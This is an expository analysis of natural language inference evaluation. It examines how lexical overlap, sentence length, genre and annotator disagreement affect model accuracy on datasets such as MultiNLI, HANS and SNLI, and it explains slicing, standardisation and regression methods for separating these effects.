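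In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) used far fewer examples, made from MultiNLI's own sentences. They wanted to know whether BERT lacks the necessary grammatical knowledge or has it but hasn't learned to apply it to inference. If BERT lacks the knowledge, it should need many examples of each construction. If it only needs to learn that word order matters, a few examples of one construction should improve its accuracy on others.

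The most successful method took a MultiNLI hypothesis as the new premise and swapped its subject and object to make the new hypothesis. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became the premise for "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", with the label neutral. Min and colleagues added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs and trained BERT 15 times with each amount.

Adding 1,215 pairs, about 0.3% of the training set, raised accuracy on non-entailment examples in the overlap group from 28% to 73%, while MultiNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. On HANS's subject-object swaps, accuracy was only 53% with 101 added pairs but reached 100% with 405.

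The improvement extended to constructions that were not in the added data. Accuracy on non-entailments rose from 41% to 89% for prepositional phrases and from 33% to 83% for relative clauses. This suggests that BERT already had much of the grammatical knowledge it needed. Accuracy on passives remained low, at 13%, so BERT may not represent that construction well enough for a few examples to help. Adding pairs made by turning sentences into passives helped even less, leaving accuracy at 1%.

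BERT's overall improvement on the overlap group was smaller than the rise from 28% to 73% on non-entailments, because it also became less accurate on entailments. Min and colleagues report that the best model was similarly accurate on entailments and non-entailments. If both accuracies were near 73%, accuracy on the whole group rose from about 62% to 73%. That gain is still worthwhile, but it is only about a quarter of the gain on non-entailments.

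### Why errors can be most common at low overlap

HANS suggests that high overlap leads to errors, but analyses of natural data often find the most errors at low overlap. Yuan and colleagues found this when they trained DistilBERT on government text and tested it on travel guides. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar trend for LLMs on inference datasets involving metaphor, where accuracy tends to fall as overlap decreases and sentences get longer.

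The metaphor result is weak evidence about overlap itself because it comes from comparing whole datasets, which differ in many other ways. The comparison also measures overlap by Levenshtein distance, the number of edits needed to turn one sentence into the other. This distance is large when a short hypothesis is copied word for word from a long premise, even though the hypothesis's containment is 100%.

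Dividing pairs by both overlap and label explains why the two findings are consistent. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) trained BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI and tested them on all of SNLI, the photograph-caption corpus. They measured overlap as containment and merged contradiction and neutral into one non-entailment label. Their figures are averages over three training runs.

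| Containment | BERT, entailment | BERT, non-entailment | RoBERTa, entailment | RoBERTa, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| 60% to under 80% | 85.2% | 86.2% | 91.5% | 84.5% |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| 20% to under 40% | 64.5% | 95.1% | 78.5% | 93.8% |
| Above 0% to under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
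| 0% | 61.6% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 93.6% |

With full containment, both models get nearly all the entailments right and most of the other pairs wrong. At low containment, the pattern reverses. BERT misses almost half of the entailments between sentences that share few words, such as "Several young people sit at a table playing poker" and "Youthful Human beings are gathered around a flat surface to play a card game."

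A slice's overall accuracy depends on its mix of labels. If 89.2% of full-containment pairs were entailments, as in MultiNLI's training data, BERT's accuracies in the top row would average about 90%. For pairs with containment above 0% but under 20%, the average would fall below that if more than about 15% were entailments, and would be about 83% if one-third were. BERT can therefore have higher overall accuracy in the overlap range where it does worst on one label.

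In the table, the severe bias towards entailment that HANS shows appears only when every word of the hypothesis is in the premise. When at least one word is new, BERT gets 83% or more of the non-entailments right. The bias against entailment at low overlap is milder, but covers a much wider range of pairs. Older models may differ. The sentence encoder InferSent favoured entailment on the mismatched pairs that Nangia and colleagues tagged for high overlap, even though most of those hypotheses presumably had at least one new word.

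Methods designed to improve HANS scores did little to improve accuracy on the low-overlap entailments. One of them, product of experts, trains a weak model to pick up shortcuts and uses its predictions to reduce the main model's reliance on them. It raised BERT's accuracy on HANS's non-entailments from 29.3% to 62.2%, but lowered it from 98.5% to 71.6% on HANS's entailments and from 84.2% to 80.0% on MultiNLI. On SNLI's low-overlap pairs, it performed about as well as ordinary training, a weakness that HANS scores alone would not reveal.

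Rajaee and colleagues also tested models before fine-tuning and found no preference for either label. A few training examples were enough to create a bias towards entailment, and balancing those examples by overlap reduced it. These results support the view that the shortcut comes from the inference data rather than pre-training.

Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021), in *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, measured how well shared words predict the label in ordinary MultiNLI pairs. They trained a model with every word hidden except those that occurred in both sentences. It scored 56.3%, compared with the roughly 35% expected from always choosing the most common label. Some of that accuracy may come from which words the sentences share, not just how many.

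Asael and colleagues then collected the development pairs that this limited model got wrong. BART, an encoder-decoder model that saw the full sentences, scored 79.7% on these pairs and 86.4% on the whole set. The 6.7-point difference understates how much harder these pairs were, because the whole set includes them. On the pairs that the limited model got right, BART's accuracy works out at roughly 92%, which is 12 points higher than on the pairs that the limited model got wrong. Not all of that gap is due to misleading overlap, since a pair that one model gets wrong may be hard for other reasons.

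They also built a version of BART that could not use the shared words as a shortcut. It was about two points more accurate on the difficult pairs than on the whole set, so the gap had disappeared. However, it scored only 65.6% on the difficult pairs, 14 points below ordinary BART. Its accuracy also fell on the whole set, so closing the gap did not improve the model.

### Is HANS too unlike ordinary text?

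HANS's sentences are short, repetitive and sometimes odd ("The judge by the actor stopped the banker"), while MultiNLI's come from sources such as novels, telephone calls and government reports. A model might fail on HANS because the sentences are unfamiliar, in which case the scores would be weak evidence of how the model handles real text.

Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the results well. The entailment examples in HANS use the same vocabulary and similarly artificial sentences as the non-entailment examples, yet models get almost all of them right. But a model might answer "entailment" whenever it is given a strange sentence with familiar words, so this comparison doesn't rule out unfamiliarity as the cause.

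Natural sentences provide better evidence than templates. One of the 526 development pairs that all 100 BERT runs got wrong is about a man called Ca'daan and two horses. In the premise, he keeps a promise to his mare, leaves Whitebelly in Fena Dim and borrows his uncle's horse, Gray Cloud. The hypothesis is "Ca'daan kept his word to Gray Cloud and borrowed Whitebelly from his uncle." It swaps the two horses, just as HANS examples swap nouns. The results on SNLI show the same failure across a corpus of human-written pairs, and Min and colleagues improved HANS scores by adding altered MultiNLI sentences that look nothing like the templates to the training data.

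Wrong labels can make up a large share of a rare group such as the natural exceptions. If MultiNLI's writers had mislabelled 3% of the full-containment entailments, those mistakes would account for about a quarter of the 261 exceptions. The same problem could lower the SNLI scores in the top row of the table. HANS largely avoids it because its templates determine the labels.

HANS is good evidence that a model uses a shortcut, but a poor guide to how many errors the shortcut causes in practice, because half of its pairs break the overlap rule. In MultiNLI, only 11% of the full-containment training pairs break it, or 0.07% of the whole training set. The shortcut could cause many more errors than it does on MultiNLI in an application where people often reverse who did what to whom.

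### Overlap in a 2026 benchmark

Benchmark designers now try to remove the overlap cue when they write the pairs. *SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,160 inference pairs about Southeast Asian culture, in English and eight regional languages. GPT-5.2 wrote the pairs under instructions that prohibited high overlap between a premise and its entailed hypothesis, and native speakers checked them.

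Chomphooyod and colleagues then filtered out pairs that were too easy by having GPT-5.2 rewrite any pair that either a simple word-based classifier or DeBERTa labelled correctly. The 1,443 pairs that passed this filter without rewriting became the normal set, and the 717 that passed only after one or more rewrites became the hard set.

A rule that uses only Jaccard overlap tests how much of the cue remained. It predicts entailment for the highest overlap, contradiction for the middle range and neutral for the lowest. The scores are weighted F1, which averages the labels' F1 scores in proportion to how common each label is.

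| Pairs | Score of the overlap rule |
|---|---|
| Before filtering | 56.95% |
| Normal set | 54.09% |
| Hard set | 39.66% |

Filtering alone barely weakened the overlap cue, and in the finished data entailments still had the highest average overlap (0.41, against 0.34 for contradictions and 0.30 for neutral pairs). The hard set's score is much closer to the 33% or so expected from random guessing among three equally common labels. Part of that drop may be because the hard set no longer has one hypothesis of each kind for every premise and its labels are unbalanced.

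Current models rely on much more than lexical overlap. The 17 models tested averaged 84.1% on the English version of the normal set and 70.9% on the hard set. GPT-5.4 scored 89.1% and 77.5%. The hard set consists of pairs that DeBERTa had already misclassified and that require more cultural knowledge, so the 13-point average drop doesn't measure reliance on overlap. Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute most errors to missing cultural knowledge.

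Their error analysis suggests that low overlap can still mislead an LLM. They asked Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B, a model adapted for Southeast Asia, to label the English pairs with and without reasoning first. With reasoning, it wrongly labelled 44 entailments as neutral, up from 23, and 214 contradictions, up from 145. In the reasoning they examined, the model looked for matching keywords and chose neutral when it found none. Reasoning may instead have made the model stricter about what the premise guarantees. Comparing these errors at high and low overlap would help decide between these explanations.

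### Overlap in current language models

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, looked for the influence of shared words inside newer models. Their test uses three sentences: an original, a paraphrase with the same meaning, and a distractor that shares many words with the original but means something else. A model passes if its vectors for the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor's vector. They ran it at every layer of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models that specialise in producing sentence vectors.

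Shared words affected the vectors in every layer of every model, though the effect was generally weaker in later layers. The two specialised models were almost perfect when the distractor changed a name or other entity, but they struggled when it changed an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as which noun was the subject and which the object. The weakness on relations resembles BERT's failure on HANS examples that swap the subject and object.

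Rizwan and colleagues measured distances between vectors, not NLI accuracy. A model answering a question about two sentences can use information that has little effect on those distances, so these results don't show that the same models would fail at NLI. They are a reason to test current models on high-overlap pairs, but they don't predict the scores.

Recent HANS results are mostly for much older models. In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava reported that their debiasing methods raised the HANS accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa by up to 12.6 points. Baseline accuracy also varies between papers. Ordinary BERT-base averaged about 57% on HANS across the 100 runs and 63.9% in Rajaee and colleagues' experiments. That difference of about seven points is more than half of the 12.6-point gain, so a gain means little unless the researchers trained the baseline themselves under the same conditions.

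Larger or better-trained models seem to rely less on the shortcut. In Rajaee and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa scored 48.2% on HANS's non-entailments, compared with BERT's 29.3%. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) fine-tunes a larger model, Llama-2-7B, on MultiNLI and tests it on HANS. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and no one appears to have published HANS scores for the leading models of late 2026.

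A high score on HANS from a recent LLM would also be hard to interpret, because the dataset and its templates have been public since 2019 and the model may have seen them in training. Results on new pairs with different vocabulary and constructions would be easier to interpret, provided that the analyst reports accuracy separately for entailments and non-entailments.

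## Accuracy by sentence length

In MultiNLI, premise length and hypothesis length need separate analysis. Each premise was paired with one hypothesis for each label, so premise length barely predicts the label. Hypothesis length can predict it, because some labels may require longer hypotheses than others. If accuracy drops on long premises, those pairs are probably harder, but a change in accuracy on long hypotheses may only reflect a different mix of labels. The difference between the two lengths combines both effects, so it is the hardest of the three measures to interpret.

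### The long-sentence slice in MultiNLI

Williams and colleagues reported accuracy on development pairs with the "over 20 words" tag, which covers 5% of the 20,000 pairs, or about 1,000.

| | All pairs | Over 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| CBOW accuracy | 65% | 65% |
| BiLSTM accuracy | 67% | 67% |
| ESIM accuracy | 72% | 76% |
| Share of entailments | about 35% | 42% |

The tag probably refers to the hypothesis, since the average premise is over 20 words. A slice of long premises would also contain about a third of each label. In *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022) counted word pieces in the training data and found that about 10% of hypotheses have more than 20 pieces. Words are often split into several pieces, so it is plausible that 5% of hypotheses have more than 20 words.

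None of the three models did worse on this slice than on the whole set, and ESIM did four points better. But the slice has more entailments than usual, which would help a model that leans towards that label. Let e be ESIM's accuracy on entailments and o its accuracy on all other pairs. Over the whole set,

0.35e + 0.65o = 72%

If e and o are the same for long sentences, accuracy on the slice is

0.42e + 0.58o = 72% + 0.07(e − o)

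If ESIM is ten points more accurate on entailments than on other pairs, the extra entailments add 0.7 points. If it gets every entailment right, its accuracy on other pairs is 57% and the gain is 3.0 points. A constant bias towards entailment therefore can't quite explain a four-point gain, although the published figures are rounded and the true gain could be as small as three.

A bias toward guessing "entailment" that grows with sentence length could explain nearly all of the higher accuracy on long sentences. Suppose ESIM solves 58% of pairs and guesses at random among the three labels on the rest, which gives 72% overall. If it instead guesses "entailment" for every long pair it can't solve, its accuracy on long sentences is 58% + 42% × 42%, or 75.6%. Accuracy by label would show whether this happened, but Williams and colleagues don't report it.

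Comparing the models with each other partly avoids this problem, because all three labelled the same pairs. ESIM's lead over the BiLSTM grows from five points overall to nine on long sentences. The BiLSTM's fixed-size vectors may lose detail from long sentences, which would widen the gap, but the evidence for this is weak. The BiLSTM's accuracy on long sentences didn't fall below its overall average, and ESIM's lead would also grow if ESIM favoured entailment more than the BiLSTM did. The 2017 shared task's long-sentence slice is too small and unreliable to show which explanation is right.

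### How hypothesis length gives away the label

An example from the instructions for SNLI's writers shows why length and label are related. The premise is "Two dogs are running through a field." The entailed hypothesis, "There are animals outdoors", has four words. The neutral one, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", has eight, because the writer added a purpose that the premise doesn't mention.

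*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) also reports that neutral hypotheses in SNLI tend to be longer than entailed ones. The median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. Half of all hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailments.

They suggest that many writers produced entailments by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. The length effect is weaker in MultiNLI, possibly because of its mix of genres. Copying was also rarer in MultiNLI, where less than 2% of entailed hypotheses in the training data contain only words from the premise.

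Chen and Zhou (2025) published length distributions for two Chinese NLI datasets in *Quality over Quantity*. CMNLI is translated from MultiNLI and XNLI, while OCNLI's sentences were originally in Chinese.

| Hypothesis length in tokens | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMNLI, median | 16 | 17 | 15 |
| CMNLI, mean | 17.1 | 18.3 | 16.1 |
| CMNLI, share with 10 or fewer | 20.1% | 12.9% | 22.5% |
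| CMNLI, share with 31 or more | 6.0% | 7.0% | 4.1% |
| OCNLI, median | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| OCNLI, mean | 10.7 | 11.9 | 11.0 |
| OCNLI, share with 5 or fewer | 8.3% | 4.6% | 6.2% |
| OCNLI, share with 21 or more | 3.9% | 6.6% | 4.0% |

Neutral hypotheses are the longest in both CMNLI and OCNLI, as in SNLI. Chen and Zhou call length an effective feature for predicting the label, but it appears to be a weak one based on their figures. With equal numbers of each label, a rule that chose the most common label in each of their length bands would be right 37.6% of the time on CMNLI and 36.4% on OCNLI, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

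Contradictions are the shortest hypotheses in CMNLI, which Chen and Zhou attribute to the compactness of Chinese. OCNLI doesn't support this explanation, because its contradictions are slightly longer than its entailments on average. The pattern in CMNLI may instead come from the English sentences that were translated to create it.

The label distribution in CMNLI also seems to conflict with that of the English long-sentence slice. About 6% of CMNLI hypotheses have 31 or more tokens. Of these, 41% are neutral and 35% are entailments, whereas entailment is the most common label in the English slice, which is about the same size. Translation may have changed which hypotheses are longest, or the English tag may not measure hypothesis length. Anyone could check this by counting labels at each hypothesis length in the public MultiNLI files.

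Models can pick up a length cue from the solved examples in a prompt. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, Schoch and Ji (2025) tested five models with up to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model 16 examples, choosing the shortest available for one label and the longest for the other. They divided the test data into six equal groups by length and measured accuracy for each label separately. On HANS, accuracy on each label fell for test pairs whose length didn't match that of the label's examples.

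With Llama 3, an average length difference of about three tokens between the labels' examples was enough to create this bias on HANS. On a paraphrase dataset, the bias generally appeared with about eight examples and grew with more. Among OPT models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, larger models were not consistently more resistant. An analyst who puts examples in a prompt should therefore balance their lengths across labels, because the prompt itself may otherwise lower accuracy at some sentence lengths.

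### Longer hypotheses contain more claims

Few MultiNLI hypotheses are long enough to make many claims. *DocNLI* (Yin, Radev and Xiong, 2021) introduced a dataset whose hypotheses range from one sentence to hundreds of words. Its premises are mostly paragraphs and documents, and its two labels are entailment and not-entailment. The models' F1 scores fell steadily as the hypotheses got longer. Schuster and colleagues found a similar decline with SENTLI, a T5 model they trained on five sentence-level datasets, and suggested that longer hypotheses are more ambiguous because they make more claims.

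In DocNLI, however, hypothesis length also depends on where a pair came from. The short hypotheses come from Adversarial NLI and from questions and answers about Wikipedia paragraphs. The long ones are news summaries, and Yin and colleagues made the false versions by replacing words, names or sentences in real summaries. The decline could therefore mean that altered summaries are hard to detect, whatever their length.

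F1 scores are also hard to compare across lengths because they depend on how common entailments are. Only 12% of DocNLI's test pairs are entailments, so random guessing scores about 0.20. In a length group where a third of the pairs were entailments, it would score 0.40. Each real summary has several false versions, so entailments are probably rarer among long hypotheses. That would lower F1 even if the model were equally good at every length. Reporting accuracy by label for each source would separate these effects.

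### Premises of a paragraph or more

A long premise surrounds the relevant clause with irrelevant ones and contains more words that could be wrongly matched to the hypothesis. It may also exceed the model's input limit, in which case the software usually cuts off the end.

The input limit hardly matters in MultiNLI, because about 90% of premises have 50 word pieces or fewer and models such as BERT accept 512. But researchers sometimes set a lower limit to save memory. For example, Chen and Zhou used 128 tokens for their Chinese BERT model. An analyst who finds low accuracy on very long premises should check this limit first.

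Mishra, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks*, trained a RoBERTa model on MultiNLI and tested it on much longer premises. They turned four reading-comprehension datasets into NLI pairs, using the passage as the premise and combining each question and answer into a hypothesis. Accuracy fell sharply once premises passed 150 words. It fell much less for a model trained on pairs from RACE, one of the four datasets.

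This comparison favours the RACE model because the test data included RACE pairs, which have the longest passages of the four, averaging 271 words. The RACE model also scored 73.6% on CosmosQA, against 38.1% for the MultiNLI model, although CosmosQA's passages average only 75 words. Most of that advantage must come from something other than practice with very long premises, such as familiarity with reading-comprehension questions.

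A second experiment in the same paper gives better evidence. Mishra and colleagues used the models to rank statements from machine-written summaries by how well a news article supported them. With single sentences as premises, the MultiNLI model ranked a correct statement first 81.8% of the time, compared with 56.0% for RoBERTa without NLI training. With whole articles and summaries, the MultiNLI model scored 49.5% and RoBERTa 50.5%, so MultiNLI training no longer helped. Splitting the articles and summaries into sentences raised the MultiNLI model's score to 66.4%. The articles average 738 words, which exceeds the model's input limit, so truncation may explain part of the low score on whole articles.

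To isolate the effect of premise length, Schuster and colleagues kept only the 5,932 DocNLI pairs with hypotheses of 20 tokens or fewer. SENTLI's F1 score stayed high on premises much longer than those in its training data, then fell sharply near the 512-token limit. This is the clearest evidence that truncation causes errors. DocNLI's original results also fit this explanation. The models' scores changed little once premise and hypothesis together passed 450 words, probably because the software was discarding the extra text.

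For short hypotheses with premises longer than the limit, SENTLI had an F1 of only 0.21. Schuster and colleagues then had it compare the hypothesis with each premise sentence separately. The label is entailment or contradiction, whichever scores higher on any single sentence, or neutral if neither score exceeds 0.5. This raised F1 to 0.41, but the method can fail when the label depends on combining several sentences.

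A higher input limit does not always solve the problem. Yin and colleagues trained Longformer, a relative of RoBERTa designed for long documents, with a limit of about 1,300 tokens. It scored 44.4% on DocNLI, compared with 61.2% for RoBERTa-large, though Longformer was the smaller model. *The NLP Task Effectiveness of Long-Range Transformers* (2022) reports that XLNet, another long-input model, scored 40.4% with segments of 256 tokens but 24.3% with 512.

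Schuster and colleagues tested several ways of finding the sentences in a contract that support or contradict a hypothesis. They retrieved enough sentences to find 80% of the relevant ones. When they ranked sentences by shared words, giving rare words more weight, only 5.7% of the retrieved sentences were relevant, compared with 41.2% when they used SENTLI's entailment and contradiction scores. A long document evidently contains many sentences that resemble the hypothesis without helping to decide it, but these results don't show how often such sentences mislead an NLI model.

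Irrelevant text seems to make the final decision harder. SENTLI had an average F1 score of 0.78 across entailment and contradiction when given only the relevant contract sentences. On full contracts, which average about 2,400 tokens, it scored 0.42 with the sentence-by-sentence method. Running the model again on the most promising sentences raised this to 0.53. The 0.78 score excludes neutral pairs, so irrelevant text doesn't explain the whole difference.

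Training on long premises helps somewhat. *LawngNLI* (2022) compares models on legal pairs that have both a short and a long version of the premise. On the long versions, the best model trained on long premises was five percentage points more accurate than the best model without that training. Using the same examples at both lengths makes the comparison fairer than one between datasets, although the excerpt a judge chooses may differ from the long version in more than length.

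### Long premises and current language models

Researchers don't appear to have published MultiNLI accuracy by sentence length for the leading language models of 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from fact-checking, where a model decides whether a text supports or refutes a claim, as in NLI without the neutral label.

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, tested five open models on claims for which they already had the relevant evidence. They placed it at one of 11 positions in unrelated text from Wikipedia's article on llamas, for a total length of about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on 4,000 claims from the FEVEROUS dataset. The last two columns give the best and worst results across the four lengths when the evidence was in the middle.

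| Model | Claim alone | Claim and evidence | Best with filler | Worst with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 76% | 53% (4,000) | 46% (8,000) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62% | 82% | 63% (2,000) | 52% (16,000) |
| Qwen3 8B | 61% | 81% | 69% (16,000) | 55% (4,000) |
| Qwen3 32B | 64% | 82% | 83% (16,000) | 76% (4,000) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62% | 82% | 83% (2,000) | 71% (8,000) |

The length at which accuracy starts to fall varies by model. The three smaller models had lost at least 12 points at 2,000 tokens, and Llama 3.1 8B did worse with buried evidence than with no evidence. Llama 3.1 70B lost no accuracy at 2,000 tokens but lost 11 points at 8,000. Qwen3 32B was least accurate at 4,000 tokens and had recovered fully by 16,000.

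Accuracy depended on the position of the evidence as well as on length, and was generally higher when the evidence was at the beginning or end of the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, scored at least 83% at every length when the evidence came first. Grouping results by premise length alone would not show this, so when premises are long, it helps to also record where the relevant passage is.

Longer inputs can lower accuracy even when the model can find the evidence. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tests Llama 3 8B on exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. With 30,000 extra tokens in the prompt, the model retrieved the relevant text as well as before, at 97%, but its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 39.0%.

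Newer models also lose accuracy on long inputs in related tasks. In *General Decision Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev all answered questions about long texts less accurately beyond 16,000 tokens. Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers, fell from 93.5% on the LongBench benchmark at 4,000–8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), all 26 models compared were less accurate at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000. The best at 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek V3.1, fell from 95.5% to 90.5%.

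How the researcher divides up the task can affect accuracy more than the length of the text does. In *Can AI Validate Science?* (2025), models had to find the evidence for claims in scientific papers. Given all the claims at once, a Llama model found about 60% of the evidence in short papers and 40% in those of 20,000 tokens or more. Given one claim at a time, it found about 76% and 78%, respectively.

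*Fast and Faithful* (2026) reports that contracts often have 15,000 to 30,000 tokens and clinical trial reports 20,000 to 50,000. MultiNLI's premises are far too short to reveal failures at these lengths. Evaluating a model for use on such documents requires test pairs with premises of similar length and the evidence in different places.

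## Separating genre, length, overlap and annotator disagreement

A model's low accuracy on a genre may be due to sentence length, because genres differ in more than subject matter. Williams and colleagues published several properties of each MultiNLI genre, listed here from the shortest average premise to the longest. The last column is the share of individual annotators' labels that match the gold label.

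| Genre | Words per premise | Premises parsed as full sentences | Annotator agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 14.4 | 94% | 89.4% |
| Face-to-face | 18.1 | 91% | 89.5% |
| Letters | 20.0 | 95% | 90.1% |
| 9/11 | 20.6 | 98% | 90.1% |
| Slate | 21.4 | 94% | 87.1% |
| Government | 24.4 | 90% | 87.4% |
| Travel | 24.9 | 97% | 89.9% |
| OUP | 25.7 | 96% | 88.1% |
| Telephone | 25.9 | 71% | 88.3% |
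| Verbatim | 28.3 | 93% | 87.3% |

Long premises lower Jaccard overlap, so slices by genre, length and overlap contain some of the same pairs. Premises from telephone transcripts are long, and many are not complete sentences, so spoken style itself may not be the cause of a low telephone score.

Annotators tend to agree less on genres with longer premises. Agreement averages 89.8% in the four genres with the shortest premises and 88.0% in the other six. Travel guides are the main exception to this trend. The correlation between premise length and agreement is −0.53, which could be due to chance. With only ten genres, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.63 to be statistically significant.

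The correlation between average premise length and accuracy across the ten genres differs by model: it is −0.49 for CBOW and 0.03 for ESIM. Neither correlation is significant, and genre averages can't show whether long premises are harder within a genre. But length probably doesn't explain ESIM's low score on Slate, because Slate's premises are slightly shorter than the MultiNLI average.

### Crossing the slices

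The most direct way to separate genre from length and overlap is to slice by all three at once. For example, an analyst can compare only the Slate and government pairs that have premises of 16 to 30 words and medium containment. This makes no assumption about how length or overlap affects accuracy.

The drawback is that the cells become small very quickly. The third column below is an average over the 9,815 matched development pairs, and the margins are based on an assumed accuracy of 88%.

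| Properties crossed | Cells | Pairs per cell | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genre | 5 | 1,963 | ±1.4 points |
| Genre, three length bands, three overlap bands | 45 | 218 | ±4.3 points |
| The same, and gold label | 135 | 73 | ±7.5 points |
| The same, and whether annotators were unanimous | 270 | 36 | ±10.6 points |

Real cells also vary in size. The matched set probably has only six or seven non-entailments with full containment, so most of the cells for that combination would be empty. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) makes the same point about evaluations across intersecting groups of people, where small samples greatly limit which combinations researchers consider.

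Crossing also leaves some differences inside each cell. If the top length band is "over 30 words", one genre's premises in that band might average 33 words and another's 45. Narrower bands would reduce this difference but make the cells even smaller.

### Standardising one genre to another's length mix

Standardisation needs fewer cells because it combines them into one figure per genre. It estimates what a model would score on genre B if B's premises had the same mix of lengths as genre A's. Here is an invented example with 2,000 pairs per genre.

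| Premise length (invented data) | Share of A | Share of B | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 words | 60% | 20% | 92% | 91% |
| 16–30 words | 30% | 40% | 88% | 87% |
| Over 30 words | 10% | 40% | 80% | 78% |
| All pairs | 100% | 100% | 89.6% | 84.2% |

The model appears to be 5.4 points worse on B. Within each length band, however, it is only one or two points worse. To standardise B, the analyst keeps B's accuracy in each band but weights the bands by A's shares:

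0.60 × 91% + 0.30 × 87% + 0.10 × 78% = 88.5%

The gap between A's 89.6% and this figure is 1.1 points. The other 4.3 points of the original gap come from B having more long premises.

Standardising in the other direction gives a slightly different answer. With B's mix of lengths, A would score 0.20 × 92% + 0.40 × 88% + 0.40 × 80% = 85.6%, which is 1.4 points above B's 84.2%. The gap changes because the genres differ more on long premises, which have more weight in B's mix. Neither direction is more correct, so the analyst should state which mix they used.

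Standardisation also makes the estimate less precise. B has only 400 short pairs, and after reweighting they determine 60% of its score. The 95% margin for the gap rises from about ±2.1 to ±2.3 points, so the remaining 1.1-point gap could easily be due to chance. The margin would grow much more if B had only 20 short pairs, and standardisation would be impossible if it had none.

The same calculation works for other properties. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) compares a model's performance on each group of people with its performance on the whole population after reweighting the population to match that group's inputs or labels. In NLI, reweighting by gold label would be useful for overlap slices because high-overlap pairs are mostly entailments.

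Reweighting by length doesn't adjust for properties that the analyst left out. If B's hypotheses also share fewer words with their premises, the 1.1-point gap may reflect overlap rather than genre. The standardised score also assumes a mix of premise lengths that B doesn't have. On text like B, with its long premises, the model's accuracy should be about 84%.

### Regression on all the properties

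Regression can handle more properties at once because it doesn't estimate every cell separately. The outcome is whether the model answered a pair correctly. If p is the probability of a correct answer, a logistic regression might be

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + genre + label + b₁ × length + b₂ × overlap + b₃ × overlap × entailment

Here p / (1 − p) is the odds of a correct answer. The "genre" and "label" terms are constants, with one value for each genre and one for each label, and "entailment" is 1 for entailments and 0 for other pairs. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio. If the odds ratio for length were 0.9 per ten words, ten extra words would lower the odds of a correct answer by 10%, with genre, label and overlap held fixed.

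The last term is an interaction, which lets overlap have a different effect on entailments than on other pairs. It matters because BERT gets more entailments right as overlap rises, but fewer of the other pairs. Without the interaction, the two effects could cancel and overlap would seem irrelevant. The analyst can add more interactions, such as genre with length, if there are enough pairs to estimate them. A random intercept, which is a separate constant for each premise, accounts for the dependence between pairs that share a premise.

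In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) fitted a regression of this kind to people's mistakes rather than a model's. They used 500 MultiNLI pairs relabelled by four annotators and counted a label as an error if it differed from the consensus.

| Predictor | Odds ratio, text features only | Odds ratio, with ambiguity added |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap (per standard deviation) | 0.99 | 1.02 |
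| Words per sentence (per standard deviation) | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| Negation in only one of the two sentences | 1.22 | 0.97 |
| Pair is ambiguous | – | 9.05 |

An odds ratio of 0.99 is a tiny effect. If a typical annotator makes errors on 20.0% of pairs, one standard deviation more overlap would lower that to 19.8%. Ambiguity, by contrast, would raise the error rate from about 6% to 35%. Chew and colleagues conclude that ambiguous meaning, rather than surface form, is the main reason annotators make more errors on some pairs.

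The ambiguity result is partly circular, since a pair counts as ambiguous because of how people labelled it, and the errors come from those same labels. The near-zero results for overlap and length are more informative, but the regression didn't include their interactions with the label, so opposite effects on entailments and non-entailments could have cancelled out. These results also don't show whether overlap and length affect an NLI model's errors.

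Regression fills in sparse cells by assuming that a pattern found elsewhere also holds there. If a genre has almost no short premises, its predicted accuracy on them comes from how length relates to accuracy in other genres. *A structured regression approach* uses this assumption to get usable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 examples, but the estimates are only as accurate as the assumed pattern. When two properties nearly always change together, regression can't separate their effects either, and wide intervals for both coefficients are a sign of this problem.

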